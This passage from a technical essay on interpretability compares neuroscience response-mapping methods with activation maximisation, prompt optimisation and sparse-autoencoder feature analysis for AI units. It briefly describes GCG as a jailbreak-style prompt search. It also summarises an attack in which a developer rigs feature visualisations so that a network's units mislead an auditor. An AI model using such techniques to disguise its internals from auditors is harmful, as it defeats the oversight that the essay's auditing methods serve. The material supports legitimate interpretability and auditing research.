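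Without any constraint, the result usually looks like noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that the classifier CaffeNet labels "bell pepper" but that no person would recognise as one. This happens partly because many tiny changes add up. If a unit sums the 150,528 values with weights of +0.01 and −0.01, scattered at random, turning one value from 0 to 1 changes the activation by only 0.01. But shifting every value by 0.01 in the favourable direction, which a person would hardly notice, raises the activation by 15. Adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice, exploit the same weakness and can cause a network to label a school bus an "ostrich".

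The network's design also contributes to the noise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) notes that many image networks skip or merge neighbouring positions between layers, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but adds that nobody fully understands why the noise forms. Similar artefacts still appear in unconstrained searches for images that match a concept direction (*Probing the Probes*, 2025).

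### Penalties and generators as input priors

To get legible images, researchers maximise the unit's activation minus a penalty, a(x) − R(x), or restrict the search in some other way. Each of these constraints is an input prior, as is the image generator used in searches on neurons.

| Constraint | How it works | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Size penalty | Penalises extreme pixel values | Low-contrast images |
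| Total variation penalty | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Flat patches, at the expense of real edges |
| Blurring | Blurs the image slightly at each step | Soft shapes with little fine detail |
| Random transformations | Shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step | Patterns that survive small movements |
| Image generator | Searches over a generator's codes instead of pixels | Whatever the generator draws easily |

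Researchers often combine several of these techniques. *SALVE* (2025), for instance, uses both penalties and random transformations to generate images for the SAE features of an image network. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) builds the image from waves of different frequencies instead of separate pixels, and applies the method to vision transformers as well as older kinds of image network.

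Nguyen and colleagues interpret the penalty as a statement about probability. One part of each step moves the image towards higher activation, and the other moves it towards images that are probable under the prior. For a simple unit, the effect of the prior can be worked out exactly. If the unit is linear with filter k, and the prior is Gaussian with covariance C, the search maximises

k·x − ½ xᵀC⁻¹x

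The slope of this expression is k − C⁻¹x, which is zero when x = Ck, the same formula as for the uncorrected spike-triggered average. For the neuron that reads only the first of two pixels correlated at 0.8, a search with a realistic prior would return (1, 0.8), just as averaging realistic images did. A plain size penalty treats the pixels as uncorrelated and would return (1, 0). So a prior that makes synthetic images look more natural can also bring back the misleading correlations of natural images.

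Olah and colleagues describe the same trade-off from experience with real units, which aren't linear. Weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but produce images unlike anything the network normally processes. A strong learned prior, such as a generator, may make it unclear which parts of the image came from the unit and which from the prior.

For the bell pepper unit, searches over pixels often produce several pieces of shiny green skin scattered across the image, while searches with a generator produce more realistic whole objects. Depending on the method, a researcher might therefore conclude that the unit detects a texture or a vegetable. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the network learned the pepper's overall shape. The scattered pieces may come from the search method, since adding another piece of skin is an easy way to raise the activation when each pixel changes separately.

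Even a clear image may not show what distinguishes a unit from others. An image optimised for CaffeNet's "hartebeest" unit will probably also activate its "impala" unit strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. To find what separates the units, a researcher has to maximise one unit's activation relative to the others.

### From pixels to tokens

Gradient ascent doesn't work directly on text, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, so researchers have tried optimising these lists and then replacing each with the nearest real token. But the real tokens can activate the unit far less than the optimised lists did.

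Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for making chatbots comply with harmful requests, uses the gradient to choose which token swaps to test. It represents each position in the prompt as a list with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to this list roughly estimates how the activation would change if another token took that place. GCG then runs the model on some of the most promising swaps, keeps the best one, and repeats.

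GCG usually produces gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, developed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to find more readable prompts. It maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t)

where f(t) is the unit's activation on the prompt t and H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy. To compute H, the program takes the probability p that a language model gave each token after reading the tokens before it, and averages −ln p. If every token had a probability of 1 in 40, H would be 3.7, which is about average for 12-token excerpts from the Pile. Thompson and colleagues consider prompts below 6 to be reasonably ordinary text.

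The constant λ decides how much fluency counts. One of the neurons they studied, in the language model Pythia-12B, responds to phrases such as "for example". A readable prompt ending in "so for example" had an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. A garbled one had 10.16 and 8.16. With λ at 0.1, the garbled prompt wins by 9.34 to 6.99, but with λ at 1 the readable prompt wins by 3.86 to 2.00. No single value suits every unit, so EPO uses several at once:

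1. The program starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and sets eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, it uses the gradient to list the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. It makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a token from these lists.
4. It runs the model on all 256 variants and keeps the best one for each value of λ. The same variant can win more than once.
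5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds it discards all the prompts except one, which helps it to escape from dead ends.

A run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor and produced prompts ranging from fluent ones that activated the unit moderately to garbled ones that activated it strongly.

For the "example" neuron, EPO found inputs that someone reading a text sample would probably miss, including the misspelling "exmaple" and the redundant "i.e. for example". At a cross-entropy of 4, its prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than comparable passages among the 64 top examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. But across 60 runs from different random starts, maximum activations ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Thompson and colleagues note that many unrelated prompts activate this neuron up to about 5, so a researcher who stopped after an unlucky run could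 have concluded that it responds to something else. For another neuron, the highest-scoring prompts shared no clear theme.

EPO's advantage also shrinks when the prompts have to look ordinary. In a test with random directions in activation space, its best prompts beat the best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile. When Thompson and colleagues allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the Pile passages were slightly ahead.

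### ContextBench and ADAPT

EPO changes one token at a time, which is a problem when a word consists of two tokens. Replacing either half alone makes the text worse, so EPO may never reach a better word. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests two remedies. In EPO-Assist, the language model GPT-4o generates new prompts from EPO's current ones every 50 rounds. In EPO-Inpainting, every 15 rounds, a second language model replaces some of the tokens, leaving in place the quarter that activate the unit most and a random selection of the others.

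The benchmark used to test these methods has 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the aim was to activate an SAE feature with fluent text. The baselines were GCG, the top-activating examples from a text corpus, and GPT-4o, which wrote its own text after reading those examples and an automatic description of the feature. The table shows how often each method achieved a higher activation than the others, counting only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

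| Method | Beat GPT-4o | Beat the top dataset examples | Beat standard EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 97.3% | 95.1% | – |
| EPO-Assist | 98.7% | 94.9% | 57.0% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 98.6% | 96.9% | 60.0% |
| GCG | 82.1% | 68.8% | 6.3% |

Graham and colleagues chose the cross-entropy range of 3 to 9 to match human-written text, and cross-entropy agreed closely with people's fluency ratings on a sample of outputs. But the upper limit seems generous. It is almost five standard deviations above the average Thompson and colleagues measured for short excerpts, although the two groups used different models. Some of the wins over dataset examples may therefore come from text that nobody would write.

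The searches corrected some descriptions of what features respond to. The top examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but methods based on evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO) activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another feature responded mostly to the number "1", although its published description suggested something else. The description misled GPT-4o, while the EPO-based methods, which did not use it, found inputs that activated the feature strongly.

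Another 500 tasks asked the methods to rewrite a sentence in a story so that a different word became likely later on. In one story, economists had to find a healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO inserted the word "shingles", which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. The search had met its objective without finding the kind of input the researchers had in mind, and the same can happen with a unit. (The remaining ten tasks concerned planted triggers, which the searches mostly failed to recover.)

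Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tested a different remedy on 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT first builds prompts by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the prompts that activate the feature most. It maintains three separate groups of prompts so that one early success can't dominate the search. It then improves the prompts for 25 rounds, using GCG's gradient-guided swaps and swaps drawn from the model's predictions.

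ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST, which doesn't use gradients, on 84.0%. EPO beat GCG on only 36.8% of features here, compared with 92.4% in ContextBench. The results probably differ mainly because Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations and did not exclude gibberish, so EPO gained nothing from its fluency penalty. They also gave GCG six independent prompts, while EPO's prompts tend to become minor variations of each other.

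Cardoso and colleagues question whether fluency helps. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations it reached, and the penalty they tested for readability did not make its prompts easier to interpret. Three raters scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). For GCG, ratings rose with activation (r = 0.645), even without a penalty. However, the raters saw an explanation of each feature and its top examples alongside the prompts, so their scores measure how well people can recognise a known pattern, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

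### Predicting responses to ordinary images

A description of a unit should predict how it responds to ordinary inputs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images help people predict these responses. Participants saw reference images for a channel of the image network InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references made by Olah and colleagues' method, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs as references, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average.

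The gap also appeared when participants saw only one reference image (65% against 73%), and experts did no better than lay people. The experiment had only 10 participants in the main part and 23 in a second, but both parts gave the same overall result. Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by choosing new photographs with extremely high or low activations, so the 82% is closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy expected for moderate activations.

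After their result, a synthetic image has to improve on a handful of photographs that take almost no effort to find. Later methods have tried to make synthetic images more realistic. A 2023 method described by Zhu and Cangelosi keeps each spatial frequency at the strength it has in natural images and optimises only how the waves line up. *VITAL* (2025) aligns synthetic images with the distribution of real ones. More realism may make the images easier to interpret, but it also strengthens the prior.

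### Visualisations that show the wrong thing

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a developer can make the synthetic images produced by activation maximisation show almost anything. Suppose one unit responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. The developer adds a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, and a new unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is synthetic. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation starts from noise, which the classifier labels as synthetic, so the search produces an image of a doughnut.

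Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and could make a unit's image show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Their second method, which needed no classifier, used the fact that synthetic images often activate units far more than any photograph does. They added components that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the natural maximum. All 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then gave nearly identical images, and its accuracy on photographs didn't change.

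A developer with something to hide could therefore disguise a unit from an auditor. The attack assumes that the auditor uses a known method and can't change its settings or starting point. An auditor who started from photographs instead of noise might evade the classifier, at least while the image still looked natural.

Most networks contain no such trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unmodified InceptionV1. They optimised images for its output classes and compared the activations from these synthetic images with those from photographs in each layer. They scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the network, synthetic images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class. Photographs of cats, for example, were about as similar to synthetic cats as to photographs of pizzas.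 The similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, because a synthetic image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. The low scores in the middle layers are more serious, because units there are supposed to detect parts of objects. The test covered one network and one visualisation method. Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new method run the same check, and that researchers use visualisations to explore ideas but not to confirm them.

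They also prove that, for almost any broad class of functions, a function's highest and lowest points aren't enough to reliably predict its other values, because there is always another function with the same two extremes that behaves quite differently in between. This is a worst-case result that covers functions far stranger than most units. People's 82% accuracy shows that a synthetic image is often informative in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to be for the particular unit an auditor cares about.

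### What synthetic inputs can add

A main reason to build inputs instead of collecting them, according to Olah and colleagues, is that optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested this claim by asking people which of two patches of a photograph, if covered, would change a unit's activation more. People were right 67% of the time with synthetic images to guide them and 60% of the time with no guiding images, but the synthetic images gave no significant advantage over alternatives.

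This is weak support for the claim, although the test also depends on how well people can read the images. The prior is another reason for caution. A fluency penalty favours text to which a language model assigns high probability, and ordinary text tends to mention hospitals and illness together. The penalty therefore makes a search for text that activates the hospital unit from the earlier example less likely to produce a passage about a hospital car park, which could show that the unit doesn't depend on illness.

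The stronger reason to search is that it can find inputs a dataset lacks. This matters in an audit, where the most important input may hardly ever occur in ordinary text. A sample may not contain the phrase "i.e. for example", but the activation it produces suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, which a researcher can then test. Cardoso and colleagues add that a search can combine objectives. When they optimised a prompt for both a feature about Marvel films and one about magnets, ADAPT produced "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark.

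Computing time also affects the choice. Running a model over a large corpus takes a lot of computation, but it provides examples for thousands of features at once, whereas each synthetic search covers one. Each run took Cardoso and colleagues about 80 seconds, so searching once for each of 16,384 features would occupy one graphics processor for about 15 days. Synthesis therefore suits a shortlist of suspicious features better than a survey of all of them.

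### Why the peak can be untypical

Even a perfect search may return an input unlike anything the unit normally responds to. In an example from Ferenc Huszár's *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*, a unit detects Gaussian noise, like the random speckle on an untuned television, by responding more strongly to images that are more probable under the Gaussian distribution. The most probable image has every pixel at its average value, so activation maximisation would return a flat grey square with no speckle.

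The grey square is also very far from any real sample. If each pixel value has a standard deviation of 1, its squared distance from the mean averages 1. An image with 150,528 values therefore has a total squared distance of about 150,528, which puts it about √150,528, or 388, from the grey square. Almost every sample lies between 386 and 390. *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020) gives the general rule that samples in d dimensions lie about √d from the centre. The grey square is more probable than any other single image, but so many more images lie about 388 away that random sampling practically never produces anything close to grey.

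Leavitt and Morcos (2020) retell the example in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* as a warning against assuming that a visualisation is representative of a unit's behaviour. The unit is imaginary, and a real noise detector might work differently. But the example shows that a description based on ordinary inputs can be right even when the optimum looks strange. A researcher who saw only the grey square might reject the correct label, "noise".

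Text has a similar problem, because the prompts with the lowest cross-entropy are not the most natural. Graham and colleagues found that very low values often come from repeating the same word, so they set a lower limit of 3 as well as an upper one. ADAPT has an optional setting that applies no fluency penalty below a chosen threshold, which also avoids rewarding text for being more predictable than ordinary writing.

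Many other inputs can activate a unit just as strongly as the one a researcher finds. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) started from 120 photographs that strongly activated 12 units of an image classifier, then searched for and found images that differed greatly from them in pixels but produced about the same activation.

### Running more than one search

Wang and Ponce's use of two generators on the same neuron also suits AI units well. A researcher might search for an image once with a total variation penalty and once with a generator, or search for text once with EPO and once by asking a language model to write candidates. If one search gives patches of shiny green skin and the other gives whole peppers, the results share a shiny green surface, and the researcher still has to test whether the shape matters. As with datasets, the two priors should be as different as possible.

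Repeating the search from several starting points matters at least as much for AI units as it does for neurons. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation in the dataset. Starting from text the model had written beat starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. If only one run in ten finds a unit's strongest inputs, six runs will all miss them 53% of the time, and a 90% chance of finding them requires 22 runs.

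With images, by contrast, Nguyen and colleagues note that searches from different random starts often end at similar images, so this similarity doesn't show that the unit has only one preferred input. Olah and colleagues therefore optimise several images together while favouring differences between them. For one InceptionV1 unit, a simple search suggested that it responded to the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The more varied images included some without eyes, which suggested that it responded to the texture of fur. The dataset examples supported this and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

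The researcher should also report how the activation reached by the search compares with those from natural inputs. Cardoso and colleagues divide the search's activation by the highest in the dataset. A ratio below 1 means the search failed to match an input already in the dataset. A ratio far above 1 means the unit is outside its usual range, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it responds to ordinary inputs and where Geirhos and colleagues' second trick operates. The ratio depends on the size of the dataset. For the goldfish unit that Xiao and Kreiman studied, the synthetic image's ratio was 2.4 against the best of 10,000 photographs but only 1.8 against the best of 1.4 million.

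AI units show no trial noise or fatigue, so researchers can skip some of the precautions that neuroscientists take. They don't have to show the winning input again to check that its high response wasn't due to chance, or mix in reference images to detect a decline in the unit's responses.

Researchers who search for images can also use exact gradients instead of the gradient-free methods that living neurons require. Gradients are less useful for text because they describe the effects of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. Cardoso and colleagues found that the token swaps that improved a prompt were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking of candidates, although the top-ranked swaps included a disproportionate share of the largest improvements. The gradient often undervalued punctuation and formatting tokens, so a search that relied on it alone would rarely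 try them.

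## Inputs below the peak and units with several drivers

A unit's strongest inputs are only a small fraction of the inputs that activate it. If an SAE feature is active on 1% of the tokens in a 10-million-token sample, it is active 100,000 times, and its top 20 examples are 0.02% of those activations. The rest might be responses to fainter versions of the same pattern or have a different cause. Neuroscientists have methods for measuring a cell's response at every level and for detecting when it has more than one cause.

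### The full response curve

An experimenter who has estimated a cell's filter can use Bayes' rule to work out how the cell responds to every level of the filter's output, x:

P(spike | x) = P(spike) · P(x | spike) / P(x)

Schwartz and colleagues estimate the two distributions on the right with histograms, one for the inputs that preceded spikes and one for all inputs. Dividing the first histogram by the second in each bin gives the shape of the response curve. In the invented example below, a cell fires 1,000 spikes in response to 10,000 inputs, with at most one spike per input.

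| Filter output | Inputs | Share of inputs | Spikes | Share of spikes | Ratio of shares | Chance of a spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 1,600 | 16% | 16 | 1.6% | 0.1 | 1% |
| −1 to 0 | 3,400 | 34% | 68 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0 to 1 | 3,400 | 34% | 340 | 34% | 1 | 10% |
| 1 to 2 | 1,360 | 13.6% | 408 | 40.8% | 3 | 30% |
| Above 2 | 240 | 2.4% | 168 | 16.8% | 7 | 70% |

The last column is the ratio multiplied by the overall chance of a spike, 10%. Outputs above 2 are more than twice as likely to produce a spike as outputs between 1 and 2, but they are so rare that 83% of the spikes come from lower outputs. Outputs between 1 and 2 produce the most spikes, so someone who looked only at the inputs that preceded spikes would mistakenly think the cell prefers that range.

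### Cells with more than one filter

An average points in only one direction, so it can't represent a cell with two filters. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the cell's response is

r = max(0, x₁)² + max(0, x₂)²

The cell has the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1), and either pixel can drive it alone. The spike-triggered average (STA) is (0.80, 0.80), which points 45 degrees away from both filters. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the cell adds the two pixels together before responding. Schwartz and colleagues describe a simulated cell with four filters for edges at different orientations. Its STA looked like a round spot with a surrounding ring and had no preferred orientation.

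Spike-triggered covariance (STC) compares how widely the inputs are spread instead of where their average lies. If the inputs have a mean of zero and nᵢ spikes follow input sᵢ, with N spikes in total, then

STC = Σ nᵢ (sᵢ − STA)(sᵢ − STA)ᵀ / (N − 1)

For every direction, this matrix gives the variance of the inputs that came before spikes. A computer finds the directions in which this variance differs most from the variance of all inputs. For the two-pixel cell, the variances are as follows.

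| Direction | Variance of all inputs | Variance before spikes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 2.00 |
| Any pixel the cell ignores | 1 | 1 |

The direction (1, −1) stands out because some spikes follow a bright first pixel and others a bright second pixel, and these inputs lie far apart along it. STC can also find filters when the STA is close to zero, as it is for a cell that squares its filters' outputs. It can reveal suppression along a direction where the inputs that precede spikes vary less than all inputs do, since inputs with large positive or negative values along that direction rarely precede a spike.

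Some variances will differ by chance. Schwartz and colleagues therefore shift the spikes in time by random amounts, which breaks their link to the inputs, and repeat the analysis 1,000 times to see how large the chance differences are.

### Why STC needs Gaussian inputs

The STA only requires spherically symmetric inputs, but STC requires Gaussian ones. Suppose all the inputs have the same length, as spherical symmetry allows. An input far along one direction then has little length left for the others. If the cell fires for inputs far along (1, 1), the inputs before spikes will have low variance along (1, −1), even if that direction has no effect on firing. This doesn't happen with white Gaussian inputs, because their positions along perpendicular directions are independent.

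Black-and-white noise causes the same problem. Schwartz and colleagues showed such noise to a simulated neuron with two suppressive filters, and STC found four suppressive directions, two of them artefacts. They removed the artefacts by grouping the inputs by the STA filter's output and equalising the variance within each group, but they know of no general remedy.

### A space, but not the filters in it

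Even with perfect data, the STA for the two-pixel cell is (1, 1) and STC gives (1, −1), whereas the cell's filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both pairs span the same plane, so the analysis has found the right plane but not the filters themselves. Many other pairs span that plane too. If u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, then x₁ = (u + v)/2 and x₂ = (u − v)/2, so a model that uses u and v with a suitably rewritten formula predicts the same responses.

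Looking for the strongest input wouldn't answer the question either. When both pixels are positive, r is the squared length of the input, so (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1.41, 1.41) all give a response of 4.

The experimenter can still measure how the cell responds across the plane by dividing one two-dimensional histogram by another. The result predicts the cell's responses but doesn't show which filters it physically uses. Schwartz and colleagues also warn that the number of filters found is a minimum, because noise can hide weak ones.

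### Most and least exciting images

STC relies on noise, which rarely drives cells in higher visual areas. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) used digital twins to study both ends of a neuron's response range with natural images. They recorded from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, using two macaques for each area, and showed between 7,500 and 15,000 different images per session. They kept the 443 neurons in V1 (98%) and 205 in V4 (52%) whose twins predicted the average response to new images with a correlation above 0.4.

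Karantzas and colleagues then ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins. Some neurons responded strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. Others fired steadily even when the screen was grey, and images could raise or lower this baseline rate. The researchers concentrated on neurons with these more graded responses, 315 in V1 and 168 in V4. For each one, they picked out the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses. They also used gradients to turn random noise into a most exciting and a least exciting image.

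A neuron's least exciting images had about as much in common as its most exciting ones. According to DreamSim, a model of how similar images look to people, the ten least exciting images resembled each other more than random images did for all 168 V4 neurons and 281 of the 315 V1 neurons. The same was true of the most exciting images for all 168 V4 neurons and 293 of the V1 neurons. A V4 neuron might be excited by one combination of colours and contours and suppressed by another. In V1, the suppressive images often differed from the preferred ones in orientation, spatial frequency and texture at once. Simulated simple and complex cells did not show this pattern.

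Karantzas and colleagues next tested whether a neuron's activity varies along an axis between the two features. They gave each of about 200,000 images two coordinates, its similarity to the neuron's most exciting images and to its least exciting ones. For graded V4 neurons, the predicted response tended to rise steadily along this axis. The two coordinates explained 23% of the variance in predicted response on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced both reference sets. For the more selective neurons, they explained 13%, and similarity to the least exciting images contributed almost nothing.

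A description that includes what suppresses a neuron can be better than one that gives only its preferred image, but more than three-quarters of the variation remains unexplained. These results also describe the twins' responses, not the animals'. The direct evidence for suppression comes from a small set of test images that the monkeys saw, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4. Graded neurons typically fired below their baseline in response to the image with the lowest predicted response. Unlike Walker and Sinz, Karantzas and colleagues did not test their synthesised images in the animals.

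They found the same general pattern in 999 neurons from three visual areas in mice, although the features themselves differed from those in macaques.

The journal eLife publishes its reviews, and its editors called the evidence "compelling". One of the two reviewers had several reservations:

- The twins failed for about half of the V4 neurons, which could cast doubt on the V4 results. Karantzas and colleagues replied that V4 neurons are more complex and that their models lacked some context, such as the preceding images. They also pointed out that they had analysed only well-predicted neurons. This protects the results for those neurons but doesn't show that the others behave similarly.
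- Giving every image the same total contrast may not make the images equally effective for a nonlinear neuron. The revised paper concedes that contrast could still explain some of the suppression.
- Earlier studies had already found suppression by particular features, so the reviewer doubted that "dual-feature selectivity" was a major conceptual advance. The reviewer also found it unclear what the suppressive dimensions are and how they arise.

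The revision changed the text without adding new analyses. The reviewer accepted it but still listed the question about the suppressive dimensions as open.

### What suppresses an AI unit

A neuron that is almost silent at rest can hardly fire less, and for such neurons the twins couldn't reliably pick out the least exciting image. SAE features have the same problem because of ReLU. If W x + b is −0.2 for one passage and −8 for another, the feature's output is 0 for both.

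For an SAE feature, the researcher can read the value of W x + b before ReLU is applied, much as a neuroscientist might record the voltage inside a cell instead of its spikes. The passages with the lowest values are the counterpart of a neuron's least exciting images. A direction in activation space has no cut-off, so its lowest values are available without this step.

The lowest values may not mean much, however. The output is 0 at both −0.2 and −8, so the training loss doesn't directly depend on the difference between them. A better test is to add the suspected suppressor to a passage that already activates the feature. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made this kind of comparison by adding an adjective to prompts containing a noun, and some previously active features became inactive. The value before ReLU shows how strong such an effect is. A fall from 0.3 to −0.1 means the adjective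 had little effect, while a fall from 5 to −3 is clear suppression.

In some SAEs, a feature can also be inactive because other features were stronger. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score, keep only the k highest scores, and then apply ReLU. If the lowest score kept is 2.0, a feature with a score of 1.5 becomes 0 even though nothing suppressed it. Researchers should record both the score and the cut-off. A feature just above the cut-off may disappear when someone rewords the input, even if its top examples look coherent.

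An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, adds that several features may share a concept, and that absorption can leave a feature inactive on some inputs that contain its concept. An auditor who sees a deception feature at zero throughout a transcript can't conclude that the model didn't represent deception.

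### Units that respond to several things

A polysemantic unit responds to several concepts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes one in an SAE with about 4,000 features. It was active on the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers, mathematical transforms and the idea of change. A larger SAE with about 131,000 features had a separate feature for each. A question about whether Autobots (characters from the franchise) are stronger than their enemies activated the mixed feature in the smaller SAE. In the larger SAE, it activated the franchise feature but not the other four.

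Someone who read examples of all five might choose the label "transformation". Like the direction (1, 1) for the two-pixel cell, this label lies between the real drivers and describes none of them well. It would also be too broad, because many passages that activated the larger SAE's feature for change did not activate the mixed feature.

STC can't separate these drivers. At the layer where the SAE operates, the feature has only one filter, and the researcher already knows its weights. The different concepts come from how earlier layers turn text into activations, and text has no equivalent of Gaussian noise to test them with.

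*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples texts at several high percentiles of a unit's activation and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A standard clustering method then sorts the texts into k groups, and each group gets its own label. The researcher sets k in advance, so if k is 5, the method produces five groups even for a unit with one driver. Because it samples only high percentiles, it can also miss a driver that never activates the unit strongly.

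Some units that look polysemantic respond to a single word with several meanings rather than to several concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined such words, for example "cell". In SAEs for GPT-2, 18–32% of the active features in each layer did not distinguish between the meanings of a word, and an SAE four times as large gave nearly the same result. For neurons that standard measures flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. All the inputs contained ambiguous words, so this figure would probably be lower in ordinary text.

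A researcher can check for this by looking for passages that activate the unit but don't contain the shared word. The question about Autobots doesn't contain "transform", so the feature in that example responds to more than spelling.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a unit with several clear drivers as noise. Five drivers mixed together could easily look like what Kim and colleagues class as "noisy activation", so it makes sense to group the examples before rejecting the feature.

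SAE features are easier to describe than neurons on average. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, compared 100 random features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. Automatic descriptions predicted the features' activity significantly better than the neurons', and the features also scored higher on a separate test of specificity.

### What weak activations show

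Weak activations have several possible causes. The input may partly match the unit's description, as a passing mention of a hospital might. The unit may have another driver that activates it less strongly. Or an unrelated concept may overlap slightly with the unit's filter. If such a concept has a strength of 10 in the activations and an overlap of 0.1, it adds 1 to the unit's value.

A weaker driver is the most worrying of these for an auditor. The unit mislabelled "espionage fiction" in the earlier example might reach an activation of 10 on spy novels but only 5 when the model conceals its own intentions. Concealment could account for most of the unit's activity and still never appear among the top examples.

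Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured how coherent SAE features are at different activation levels. They divided each feature's activations into deciles, from weakest to strongest. A person or language model saw four passages from one decile and one passage that didn't activate the feature, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

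In a test of whether a feature's examples belong together, people were right 65% of the time across 56 features and 78% of the time on the highest activation deciles. Accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest examples than on the weakest, but it was well above chance even on the weakest. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% in the lower deciles too. Weak activations are therefore often meaningful. But the features came from a very small language model, Paulo and Belrose made the human judgements themselves, and the test doesn't measure whether a particular description fits the examples.

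Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B five passages that all activated the feature, four from one decile of activation strength and one from another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 51% of the time when four passages came from the top decile and one from the bottom. With four weak passages and one strong one, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This could be because weak examples are more varied than strong ones, so a typical strong example doesn't look out of place among them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features can't be simple on-off signals for one concept.

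Researchers often treat a feature as either on or off. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends this by default, on the grounds that the size of an activation is poorly understood. This is a reasonable precaution, but it gives an activation of 0.1 the same weight as one of 10. If most activations are weak, the results will mostly reflect inputs that nobody examined when choosing the feature's label.

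### Sampling by activation level

To find out how well a description holds below the peak, a researcher can sample each activation level separately and then correct for how common it is:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text and save the unit's value for every token, including the value before any threshold.
2. Divide the range from zero to the maximum into levels, and count the activations in each.
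3. Draw the same number of examples at random from each level, taking at most one from any document.
4. Ask a reader who can't see the activations whether the description fits each example.
5. Multiply the share that fits in each level by that level's share of all activations, and add the results.

The table shows invented results for the feature with 100,000 activations, using 50 examples per level.

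| Activation | Number of activations | Share of activations | Examples that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 80,000 | 80% | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| 2 to 5 | 16,000 | 16% | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| 5 to 8 | 3,600 | 3.6% | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| 8 to 10 | 400 | 0.4% | 50 of 50 (100%) |

The description fits all 50 examples from the top level and 70% of the 200 examples overall. But the sample contains far too many strong activations. After weighting, the description fits only about 37% of the feature's activity:

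0.80 × 30% + 0.16 × 60% + 0.036 × 90% + 0.004 × 100% ≈ 37%

Whether this is good enough depends on how the auditor uses the feature. If a monitor flags only activations above 5, the relevant figure is 91%, because the many poorly described activations never trigger it. If the auditor treats every activation above zero as a sign of the concept, the auditor will be wrong about almost two-thirds of them.

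Levels set by activation value work better here than deciles. The top decile would contain 10,000 activations, 6,000 of them below 5, so it would hide the difference between the peak and the middle of the range.

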